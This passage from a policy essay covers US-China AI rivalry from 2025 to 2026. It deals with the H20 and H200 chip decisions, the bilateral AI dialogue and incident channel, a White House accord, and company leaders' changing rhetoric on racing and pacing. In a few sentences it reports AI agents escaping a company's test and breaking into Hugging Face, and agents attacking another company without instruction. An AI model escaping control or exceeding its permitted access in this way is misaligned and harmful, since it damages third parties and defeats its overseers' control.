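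The disagreement depends partly on how decisive a lead would be. In August 2025 Sacks argued that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong, because the leading models were similar in ability. If he was right, a shipment of chips to China would have little effect on the outcome, and a long contest for customers would matter more. But if automated research could turn a few months' lead into a decisive one, computing power during those months would matter most, and a large share of the market in Brazil or Indonesia would help little.

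### The H20 and H200 decisions

The argument over selling to China centered on two Nvidia chips, the H20 and the H200. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the Commerce Department tightened its export rules in 2023. The H20's processing score is about 2,400, half the 2022 threshold, but its fast memory makes it useful for running trained models. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much.

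| Date | Decision | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | The government requires a licence for the H20, which stops sales | No end date |
| July and August 2025 | The government agrees to license the H20 again | Nvidia to pay the government 15% of the revenue |
| December 2025 | Trump announces that Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers | The government to take 25%; newer chips stay banned |
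| January 2026 | The Commerce Department starts considering H200 licences case by case | Testing in the United States, no military users, and exports of at most half the volume sold to American customers |
| 16 November 2026 | The department restricts Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres | Covers chips that Chinese companies rent instead of buying |

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the US government stopped sales, but only about $50 million worth from August to October, after sales could resume. By then the Chinese authorities had questioned Nvidia about possible tracking or remote shut-off features, which the company denied having built, and had discouraged Chinese firms from buying the H20. Lutnick's remark about addiction probably also hurt sales.

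Reuters reported in January 2026 that Beijing had approved imports of several hundred thousand H200s. But in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" while China tried to build its own chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. Weak demand counts against the hope of keeping China dependent, because a government determined to escape that dependence can tell its companies not to buy. It also means that so far the H200 decision has probably strengthened Chinese AI less than its opponents feared.

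The payments made the official reasoning harder to follow. If an H200 in China is a danger to American security, the danger is the same after the government takes a quarter of the price. The payments were also legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. For the H200, the government collected its share through a tariff on chips that enter the United States for testing before they go to China.

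The November restrictions addressed an older gap in the controls. A Chinese company that can't buy a chip may be able to rent time on the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia and train a model remotely. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Beijing opposed the new rules and threatened countermeasures.

By then, supporters of selling chips to China were in a weaker position. Huang resigned in November after *The New York Times* reported that he had had an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. China called the spying accusations groundless, and Nvidia said its board had no reason to think anyone had compromised company secrets or national security, according to The Straits Times. Lutnick, who favoured sales, faced criticism for his ties to Huang, while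 Bessent took a harder line. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but added that China would make its own if it could not buy American ones.

Trump also announced penalties that day for American companies that build data centres abroad. The companies could still sell chips and software to foreign owners, but the penalties fit poorly with the 2025 aim of spreading American technology around the world.

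### What China asked for

Three days after the White House published its action plan, China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. It called for international cooperation on safety, shared standards and help for developing countries, with the United Nations as the main forum. Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai, and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

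These proposals would serve China's interests. China has more influence in a body open to every country than in an American-led coalition, and Li's complaint about exclusivity applied to American chip controls. China could also gain customers by helping poorer countries adopt AI. Its concern about safety could still be sincere, and Chinese authorities had already warned publicly that AI might escape human control.

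But China did not offer to slow down, and the state newspaper *Global Times* attacked Dario Amodei's proposal for pacing. A country that believes it is behind has an obvious reason to distrust a slowdown, because one that applies equally to everyone could keep it in second place. Xi Jinping asked for AI to remain under human control, which is a condition on how people use it, but he did not propose a limit on its abilities or rate of progress.

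Bilateral talks gave China part of what it wanted by letting it appear as the equal of the United States in deciding how to manage AI. It could also keep campaigning for a larger role for the United Nations. Chinese officials had complained about chip controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva, but if China now expected to make its own chips, it had less reason to bring them up.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

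Trump and Xi agreed to start new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May, as Chow reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Bessent did not think the two governments would be discussing AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He planned to put American practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world". His plan resembles Amodei's entente strategy, though Bessent was already talking to China.

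His remark also gives China a reason to wait. If the United States negotiates from strength, Chinese officials may expect better terms once they have caught up, and may avoid lasting commitments until then. In a June speech, Bessent said the biggest risk to America from AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). He evidently did not see the talks as a substitute for the race.

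On 24 September, as Xi arrived at the White House for their second summit of the year, Trump ruled out new guardrails. He wrote that "super intelligence", his term for AI, would be a big topic, but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In China's account of the talks, however, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Trump was right that China didn't want to slow development either, but Xi was asking for more joint action than Trump had suggested.

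The White House announced late the next day that the two governments would hold a regular Super Intelligence Dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They would also open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, though the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz noted that some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

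Kratsios then wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, welcomed the talks on 28 September but repeated that the United Nations should have a central role, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Guo also called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", although the White House had reported that the two sides agreed on Trump's term. The two countries had agreed to talk but disagreed about whether the talks should lead to wider rules.

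### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to maintain internal controls, appoint an outside auditor and make a committee of its board responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no legal force and set no penalty for breaking it.

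The accord let Trump respond to that summer's incidents without asking Congress for a law. Because the companies did not promise to slow down, it also avoided the concern that restricting only American companies might help China. An auditor might still find weaknesses that a company had missed or preferred to hide. Whether competitors could rely on the findings would depend on each auditor's access and what it could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same difficulty with embedded evaluators.

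### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In New York on 10 November, Bessent said that besides comparing ways to test advanced models before release, he also wanted the dialogue to address how to keep human judgement in command of them and how to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. He warned that both should "harbor no illusions about the differences" between them. The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS* noted that he did not commit to limiting the pace of development. At the same event, China's ambassador, Xie Feng, said that cooperation might not solve every problem but that no problem could be solved without it.

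Trump's language had begun to change. In a CBS interview released two days before the speech, he said he did not mind guardrails, as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He claimed that China had no such restrictions. China does regulate AI, but its rules mostly cover public services, content and registration, and do not stop a laboratory from training a more powerful model.

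At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, Trump again rejected global regulation, and Xi asked for closer coordination on safety. After the two met, Trump told NBC they had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least "on a minimal basis". Asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. Back in Washington on 20 November, he announced that "the two of us" would create "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when they would be created.

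These statements conflict less than they first appear to, because Trump opposes rules set by an international body, while a deal between two presidents leaves him in control and can be as narrow as he likes. He may also have been responding to pressure at home. KJZZ linked his announcement to a growing number of technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In that month's midterm elections, voters in both parties had also shown that they opposed unlimited data-centre building. Public evidence can't show whether he had changed his mind about the danger or only about what voters wanted to hear.

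Bessent reported the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports China's account of the meeting, in which Xi asked for AI to remain "always" under human control. That is compatible with Bessent's version but much less specific, so his statement is the main evidence for the pledge. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was narrower, but both governments had published it.

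By late November neither government had explained how the military pledge would work or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What the dialogue covers and what it leaves free

The table includes the military pledge, although the leaders reportedly agreed it themselves.

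| Subject | What officials have announced | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | A direct channel for alerts | What counts as an incident and what each side must disclose |
| Testing before release | An exchange of methods | Whether anyone must test a model or hold back one that fails |
| Military decisions | By Bessent's account, a human must take part in any major operation | What counts as major, and how much the human must do |
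| Uncontrollable agents, and cyber or biological weapons in private hands | Possible topics for later talks | Any agreed response |
| Pace of development | Nothing | Size of training runs, automated AI research and the building of superintelligence |
| Chips | Nothing in the dialogue | American controls and Chinese retaliation |

The incident channel could be useful even without limits on development. In July, agents escaped from an American company's test and broke into Hugging Face. If escaped agents broke into a Chinese power company instead, Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might suspect the US government. A quick message explaining that the attack was an accident, with technical details to help stop it, could prevent retaliation.

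For the channel to work, the company has to notice and report the problem, and the Chinese have to believe the warning. Neither is certain. OpenAI had reportedly kept quiet about an earlier incident, and a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim it was an accident. Officials may also hesitate to send an honest warning because it could reveal what a secret system can do. Eight weeks after the White House announced the channel, The Straits Times reported that the two sides had only agreed in principle to explore it, and that its scope and operation were still unclear.

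The military pledge has a similar gap. An officer given twenty seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved in the decision, but may have no real chance to question it. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that unless it is clear which decisions belong to people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He added that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its enemies. A long pause for human judgement would undermine that aim, and the American armed forces have the same incentive to keep such pauses short.

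### A first step or crisis management

Some analysts thought the AI channel might be the September summit's most important result, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). In this view, governments have to start with something easy. Officials who meet regularly can agree on definitions and learn how the other side tests its models, and may later use that knowledge to check whether the other side is keeping to a limit. Trump's officials have planned a series of talks with China, whereas Biden's held only one round. The talks may cover autonomous agents that nobody can control, a danger close to the one that worries advocates of restraint.

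Cold War history partly supports this reading. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests that August. But both went on building weapons, and they did not agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. A hotline can accompany arms control without leading to it, and AI may develop too quickly for governments to wait nine years between the two.

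Others see the talks as crisis management between competitors, which is closer to how American officials describe them. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition" and argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to stay ahead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The talks may even help the United States compete. Former officials cited by Chow valued them for what Washington could learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, though Chinese officials can presumably learn the same about the United States.

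So far the evidence fits crisis management better. Neither government has given up anything in these talks that it wanted to keep, and each could carry out everything announced while racing as fast as it can. In the 2013 race model, better communication might reduce enmity a little, but a developer that cuts corners still gains the same advantage. The talks still have value because they could help prevent a war over a misunderstood accident, which would be a disaster whoever was ahead.

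Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, suggested judging the summits by whether they produce working arrangements that no longer need the presidents to settle every dispute. An agreed definition of an incident would be a modest start. A joint test of a model, or advance notice of a very large training run, would be stronger evidence of cooperation, because either would require a government to reveal something its rival could use.

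## Why company leaders changed their language

While governments moved slowly towards talks, the heads of the leading AI companies twice changed what they publicly asked for. In 2023 several of them proposed international institutions. In 2024 Sam Altman and Dario Amodei described a contest between democracies and autocracies, and in 2026 both called for slower development. Possible reasons for the 2024 change include forecasts that AGI would arrive sooner, Chinese progress, disappointing diplomacy, resistance to regulation, the mood in Washington, and the need for electricity, chips and government contracts. A good explanation should also account for the 2026 change, or identify something that changed in between.

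### The 2026 study of the race story

The fullest study of how companies have used the China argument is *When the Chips Are Down*, an unpublished paper from April 2026 by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. It covers the years from 2017 to early 2026 and draws on newspaper advertisements, company submissions, congressional testimony and interviews with China specialists. Liu set out the paper's argument in an article for Transformer.

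Liu argues that technology companies used the idea of a race with China to seek military contracts, lighter regulation and changes to export controls. Under Joe Biden, companies and think tanks that expected AGI soon favoured keeping chips from China. Under Donald Trump, a different group of companies and investors cited the same race to argue for selling American technology as widely as possible. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was an open secret in Washington that people could get anything done by attaching the word "China" to it.

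Transformer, which Hashim edits, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where Liu was a resident journalist. A funder with these concerns might welcome criticism of companies that resist safety rules. But Liu also names organisations the foundation supported among those that shaped Biden's policy, and readers can check most of her examples in public documents. A larger problem is that a collection of self-serving statements can't show how often people made the same argument against their own interests. Liu accepts that some advocates are sincere.

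### What Altman and Amodei asked for

| Year | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | An American licensing agency and, eventually, an international inspectorate | American testing and auditing, a secure chip supply, and a scientific panel with no regulatory powers |
| 2024 | An international testing agency in May; mainly a US-led coalition from July | A democratic coalition that keeps the lead and denies rivals chips |
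| 2025 | No government approval before release | Tighter chip controls on China |
| 2026 | Something like the IAEA in February; pacing in September; limits on superintelligence in November | Pacing in September; in November, a law that lets regulators block dangerous models; tighter chip controls throughout |

Altman changed his position more than Amodei did, going from asking for licences to opposing them. Amodei wanted to protect the chip supply in all four years. He changed his mind mostly about speed, and in 2026 he said so and gave his reasons.

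Altman had also used the China argument in private in 2017, when he reportedly told American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". Kanchwala (2026) writes in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project and that Altman reportedly tried to deceive the government. Altman may instead have believed a rumour. The claim suited OpenAI's need for money, and he risked little by making it in private.

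A few months later, OpenAI publicly promised in its Charter to help a careful rival finish first. This didn't strictly contradict the warning officials had heard about a foreign threat, but the message to the public was about cooperation. Andrew Marantz, who helped report the story of the 2017 meeting for *The New Yorker*, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that around 2014 to 2016 Altman had offered a subtle sales pitch to a public tired of boastful technology executives. In 2024, Altman may partly have been saying in public what he had already told officials.

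### Forecasts, Chinese progress and diplomacy

If AGI is close, a government may have to get ahead quickly or stop quickly. Amodei thought powerful AI might be near both in 2024, when he asked for a democratic lead, and in 2026, when he asked for pacing, so shorter forecasts alone can't explain the change in what he asked for.

A leader's beliefs about control could explain the change in language. A leader who expects to have time to make a system safe can want to build it before a rival does, then change course after hundreds of AI agents attack another company without being instructed to. This fits Amodei's explanation and the order of events. It fits Altman less well, because in May 2025 he opposed the kind of approval he had requested in 2023, and nothing had happened in those two years to show that advanced systems were safer than he had thought.

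Chinese progress came too late to cause the change in 2024, since DeepSeek released the models that alarmed Washington after Altman's article and Amodei's essay had appeared. Fear of future progress could still have influenced Altman and Amodei, and DeepSeek's success later made the existing argument for a lead more urgent. But in 2026 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3, which almost matched its leading American rivals, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026). If a shrinking lead made company leaders want to race, they should have wanted to race more by then.

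Chinese progress helps explain some of the conditions Amodei attached to pacing. American officials have accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally. They have also accused half a dozen Chinese companies of copying American models through "distillation", or training one model on another's outputs. The Straits Times reports that the Chinese government denies both charges.

Disappointment with diplomacy fits the dates better. Altman's article appeared two months after the unproductive Geneva talks, and diplomacy had revived by the time he and Amodei called for pacing. But the dates are the main evidence for this explanation. Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind in 2026, and Leopold Aschenbrenner feared cheating, so he would have distrusted a treaty even if the Geneva talks had gone well.

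### The China argument against SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the most powerful AI models test them for severe dangers and take precautions. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm invests in AI companies, so the warning matched its interests. The warning would have been true only if the required tests had slowed American developers enough to lose their lead, or had driven them out of the state.

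OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. Altman published his article on democratic and authoritarian AI while the legislature was still considering the bill, so a wish to avoid regulation may have influenced him. But he had asked for a federal agency in 2023, and wanting federal rules is consistent with opposing a state law. His opposition to federal approval in May 2025 is better evidence that he had changed his mind about regulation itself.

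Resistance to SB 1047 explains Amodei's essay much less well. Anthropic first asked for amendments, and in August Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the revised bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This support was lukewarm, but it put him at odds with much of the industry. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace* less than two weeks later, so the essay could not have helped defeat it.

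Companies had used the argument well before 2024. In an earlier account, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, described how industry and national security figures cited the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules. Transformer reports that the Meta-funded American Edge Project later ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race and argued that a patchwork of state laws would let China surge ahead. Lawfare gives similar examples from the campaign for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, including an advertisement that said "we can't let China get the upper hand".

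In August 2025 OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favoured its "pro-AI agenda" and oppose policies that might help China gain superiority. Fifteen months later, Brockman and Altman called for limits on superintelligence in an essay that proposed no one to enforce them. Brockman may have changed his mind after the incidents of 2026, or he may have thought that only the most extreme systems needed limits, but the money he helped raise went towards defeating regulation.

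### OpenAI's requests to the White House

In early 2025 the White House asked for comments on its AI action plan. Just Security lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among those that replied by the March deadline. In its summary, OpenAI wrote that people's freedom to use AI needed protection from both "autocratic powers" and "layers of laws and bureaucracy". Listing the two together made domestic regulation look like a smaller version of the threat from China.

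According to Liu, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission and connected it to every policy it proposed. These policies included faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reported that OpenAI also used China to argue against state AI bills, which it wanted federal law to override. More than 781 of these bills were pending at the time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides* (2025).

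China was a better reason for some of these requests than for others. A country with too few data centres can't train or run as many models, and copyright law affects what a company can use for training. The case for overriding every state law is weaker, because one state's requirement to label chatbots would hardly change which country leads. It is also suspicious that China was the reason given for every request. Someone worried about China could also have asked for duties, such as the strict security against theft that Aschenbrenner wanted, but none of the requests Liu describes would have burdened OpenAI much.

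That October, OpenAI (2025) told the White House that electricity, which the company needed in large amounts, was a "strategic asset" on which the American lead in AI depended. The AI Now Institute calls the combination of economic and national security goals a "critical asset" for American AI companies, because it wins them support from their own government and possibly from others. This explanation fits 2025 very well and 2024 to some extent, since Altman's four-part plan of July 2024 included infrastructure.

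Company interests explain September 2026 less well. OpenAI still needed power, chips and permits, yet it paused work on its most capable models and then shelved a release. Its interests may have changed after its agents attacked Hugging Face, because it then had to worry more about regulators, lawsuits and customers' trust. That is plausible, but anyone can find an interest to match a statement afterwards. A useful test is to compare companies that had the same evidence but different interests.

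### Anthropic and Nvidia on export controls

Anthropic and Nvidia could see the same Chinese models and read the same government plans, and both said they wanted the United States to win the AI race, but they disagreed about chip exports. Amodei wanted tighter controls because he feared that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily if it built powerful AI first. Nvidia called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world".

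Company leaders' positions on chip exports can be predicted from what their companies sell. Nvidia loses sales when the government stops chip exports to China, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers who need them. Supporting tighter controls also carried a risk for Anthropic, because the trade group that opposed them represented Amazon, one of its largest investors, but that risk was probably small compared with the benefit of keeping chips from competitors.

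A leader can benefit from a position and still sincerely hold it. We would expect Amodei to be consistent on chip controls if he believed the argument for them, but also if his interests had not changed, so we can infer little about his motives from that consistency.

Alexandr Wang's public statements changed when he changed jobs. In January 2025 he ran Scale AI, which sold services to the armed forces and had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The day after Trump's inauguration that month, Wang bought a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* to tell the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Six weeks later, he and two co-authors warned against an all-out race to superintelligence in the paper that proposed MAIM. In November 2026, by then at Meta, he adopted his new boss Mark Zuckerberg's idea of reserving most computing power for customers. Wang was already worried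 about superintelligence before he joined Meta, as the MAIM paper shows, but his choice of message and remedy followed his business interests.

Aschenbrenner is harder to judge. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund, which now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. He stood to gain if governments and companies followed his advice to build more of them. But the fund is also evidence that he believed his forecast of a boom, because his investors could lose heavily if AI progress disappointed. Its investments could pay off even if American companies were competing only with one another, so they are not evidence about whether China was racing.

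### The audience before and after the election

Altman and Amodei both began writing about democracies and autocracies before the November 2024 presidential election. They could not know who would win, but the argument would appeal to either party. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Biden's farewell speech, which called for safeguards against AI but insisted that America, "not China", had to lead its development. At Altman's Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both talked about beating China. The election therefore did not create the audience for talk of an AI race.

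Trump's election changed what companies could hope to gain by using the language of dominance. Biden's officials had combined chip controls with reporting requirements for developers, whereas Trump had promised to remove obstacles. Altman and several other executives and companies each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called the new administration "incredibly accessible" in Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*. At the hearing in May, Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The new audience probably helps explain why he went from requesting a licensing requirement to opposing one, but it can't explain the article he wrote the previous July, before the election.

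In September 2026 Trump rejected guardrails on AI even though most of the public disliked the technology, according to The Irish Times' *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (2026). If Altman and Amodei had still been trying mainly to please the White House, they would have had good reason to keep quiet about pacing. They may instead have been addressing voters, Congress or their own employees, since employees of frontier companies had organised the July letter about pacing.

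Investors did not seem to mind. Miller reports in *The chip war's next battleground* that Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion when it listed its shares in November, two months after Amodei's first essay. Mulgan (2026) argues in *The AI distraction machine* that technology leaders have to emphasise how powerful AI is in order to raise money, and then have to explain why the public should trust private companies with it. In his view, they talk about risk while helping to block action against it. This criticism fits some of the lobbying in 2025, but it fits Amodei's proposal of November 2026 less well, because the proposed law would let regulators stop Anthropic from training or using a model.

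Not everyone in the industry took up restraint. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations published a letter on "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which called for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify. Frontier employees released the pacing letter four days later. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* argues that the open-weights letter would spread AI through the economy, while the pacing letter could make a few companies indispensable to writing the rules. Nvidia's position fits its commercial interests, since it sells chips to whoever runs the open models. The pacing letter might help the frontier companies as Truthout fears, but many of the employees who signed it probably owned shares that could lose value if development slowed.

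### The leaders' own account

Altman and Amodei could argue that their strategy never changed because they always meant to combine a lead with restraint. The record partly supports this. Altman's 2023 plan for an international inspectorate already relied on American power over the chip supply, and Amodei combined pacing with tighter chip controls in 2026. On this account, they stressed different parts of one plan as the danger and the political situation changed.

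The Internet Governance Project (2026) objects that the two stories lead to opposite policies, and finds it strange that many leading figures want to believe both. If AI might escape human control, countries should slow down and act together, but if they are in a military race, they should develop AI as fast as they can. The policies do conflict when a developer must decide whether to train its next model now, but a country that is far enough ahead can slow down and stay ahead. Someone who believes both stories therefore needs to say how large a lead is enough and what they will do when they have it.

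Amodei did not say this in 2024, and Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026 made any delay depend on a significant lead but did not define one. His November proposal was clearer because it set minimum waiting periods. It is therefore believable that Amodei followed one plan throughout, although he left the part about restraint vague until two years after he set out the part about a lead.

This explanation fits Altman less well. His later opposition to approval before release is hard to describe as a change of emphasis, because such approval was the main restraint he had wanted the American government to impose. His support for a coalition led by the United States is easier to reconcile with his earlier views, since it is compatible with international inspections and he had hinted at something like it in 2023. He might have believed in 2025 that regulators would be slow or incompetent,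 but he would then have needed a better way to stop a dangerous release. The voluntary company promises he favoured that year were weaker than required approval.

### Belief, interest and audience

Business interests explain the public positions of companies such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz with little need to consider what their leaders believe. Amodei's motives are less clear. His support for chip controls suited both his beliefs and his business, but his support for SB 1047 and for a law that could stop Anthropic's own models is some evidence that he acted on belief. That evidence is limited because a safety law may hurt smaller competitors more, and proposing a law is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model. The best explanation for how his position changed is probably that he held a fairly steady belief that democracies should lead, but increasingly doubted that anyone could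 control what they were racing to build.

Altman's audience and OpenAI's interests explain more of the changes in his language. He told intelligence officials about a Chinese project when he wanted money, called for licensing when senators were worried about ChatGPT, and opposed approval requirements when the government wanted fewer rules. The pauses of 2026 are the main exception, because they delayed OpenAI while its competitors continued. But even the pauses followed failures that might have brought worse penalties.

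Private records from 2024 would best distinguish these explanations. If Altman's messages to colleagues that spring showed him losing faith in an international agency, he probably changed his mind before he began addressing a different audience. If the messages were mainly about which argument would win permits and contracts, the commercial explanation would be much stronger. Future behaviour may also help, particularly if Congress takes up a pacing law that would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than their rivals.

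## Whether the AI risk community helped to start the race

Some company leaders evidently believed what they said about the dangers of AI, and critics argue that this belief fed the competition. These critics accuse the AI risk community of spreading the idea that whoever builds very powerful AI first wins everything, founding companies to build it first, supplying money and techniques, and helping to write the chip controls against China. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) interviewed more than 80 people for *Ego, fear and money* and found it a paradox that those who said they worried most about AI were among the most determined to build it. Emails, grant records and participants' accounts document some of these accusations. Others are plausible but unproven, and a few are only assertions.

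### The idea that the first to arrive wins everything

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or less, could give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage. He recommended collaboration, but a reader who accepted his premises could conclude that coming second was intolerable.

OpenAI's founders knew these ideas. Musk and Altman had both read the book and met Bostrom by the end of 2015, according to a comment on *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, an online collection of the founders' messages. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, discussed by email what a "hard takeoff" would mean for OpenAI's plan to publish its research. Transformer reports that the ideas of fast takeoff and decisive strategic advantage became popular in Washington policy circles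 after the release of ChatGPT. In October 2024 Tegmark wrote that the entente strategy was gaining support among people who work on AI safety, as well as in national security.

It is harder to show that the ideas made anyone race. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about AGI in which one laboratory reaches a frontier and begins a new era, and that he sees little of this in China. That fits the view that Bostrom's readers shaped American thinking, but the difference could also be because Chinese companies have fewer chips and less money to stake on a single breakthrough. The same premises led Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI to demand a ban. So these ideas plausibly influenced the race, but they lead to racing only if someone also believes that a careful developer could control the result.

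### The founders' motives

In 2010, when few investors cared about AI, Demis Hassabis and his two co-founders at DeepMind wanted to build AGI. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel, whose firm put in £1.4 million and became DeepMind's first major backer. According to Metz and colleagues, all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky and believed that their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) recounts that Yudkowsky himself had once wanted to speed up the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis suggested to him that superintelligent machines might follow humans to Mars and destroy them there.

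DeepMind's founders later sold the company to Google for $650 million. They required that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes and that an independent board oversee any AGI. Facebook had offered the founders more money but refused these conditions. Musk attended the board's first meeting, at SpaceX in August 2015, seven weeks after he had agreed to help start a competitor.

*OpenAI Email Archives* shows how that competitor began. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". He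 also promised to support all regulation. But the June emails in Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* show that he planned to hold back a public letter on regulation until the new laboratory was under way.

Greg Brockman hoped that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and shift attention from any one company winning to humanity winning. But on the day OpenAI was announced, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited, and suggested raising salaries by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Ten weeks later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of the company's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". These messages are the best evidence for any part of the charge, because they show that people who feared AI founded OpenAI to beat DeepMind, whose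 founders also feared AI.

In an email that Fortune (2024) quotes, Musk later argued for making OpenAI part of Tesla, which he called the only path that could hope to rival Google. He left in 2018 after the others resisted his plan to take control. Dario Amodei and several colleagues at OpenAI disliked how commercial the company became after its deal with Microsoft, and asked the board to remove Altman. When that failed they left, and in 2021 a group of about 15 founded Anthropic to develop AI under much tighter controls. Anthropic later accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google. Musk started xAI in 2023. Hagy (2023) observed that Musk and Altman agreed AI could wipe out humanity and were therefore racing each other to build a safe superintelligence.

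### "Better us than them"

All of these founders made roughly the same argument: somebody would build very powerful AI whatever they did, the outcome depended on who got there first, and they would be more careful than the current leader, so they should try to overtake it. A founder can sincerely believe this and may be right. But each company can make the same argument about all the others, and outsiders can't easily check which is the most careful.

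Each new company also adds a competitor, which usually increases the danger in the 2013 race model. If skill and risk-taking count equally, enmity is 0.5 and no team knows how capable it is, the model gives no chance of disaster with two teams, about 33% with three and 50% with four. Enmity would have to fall to about 0.33 for every team to cancel the effect of the third, but Musk's emails suggest that OpenAI's founding came with more hostility towards DeepMind. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published this result two years before OpenAI was founded, so the community's own research had already warned about new entrants.

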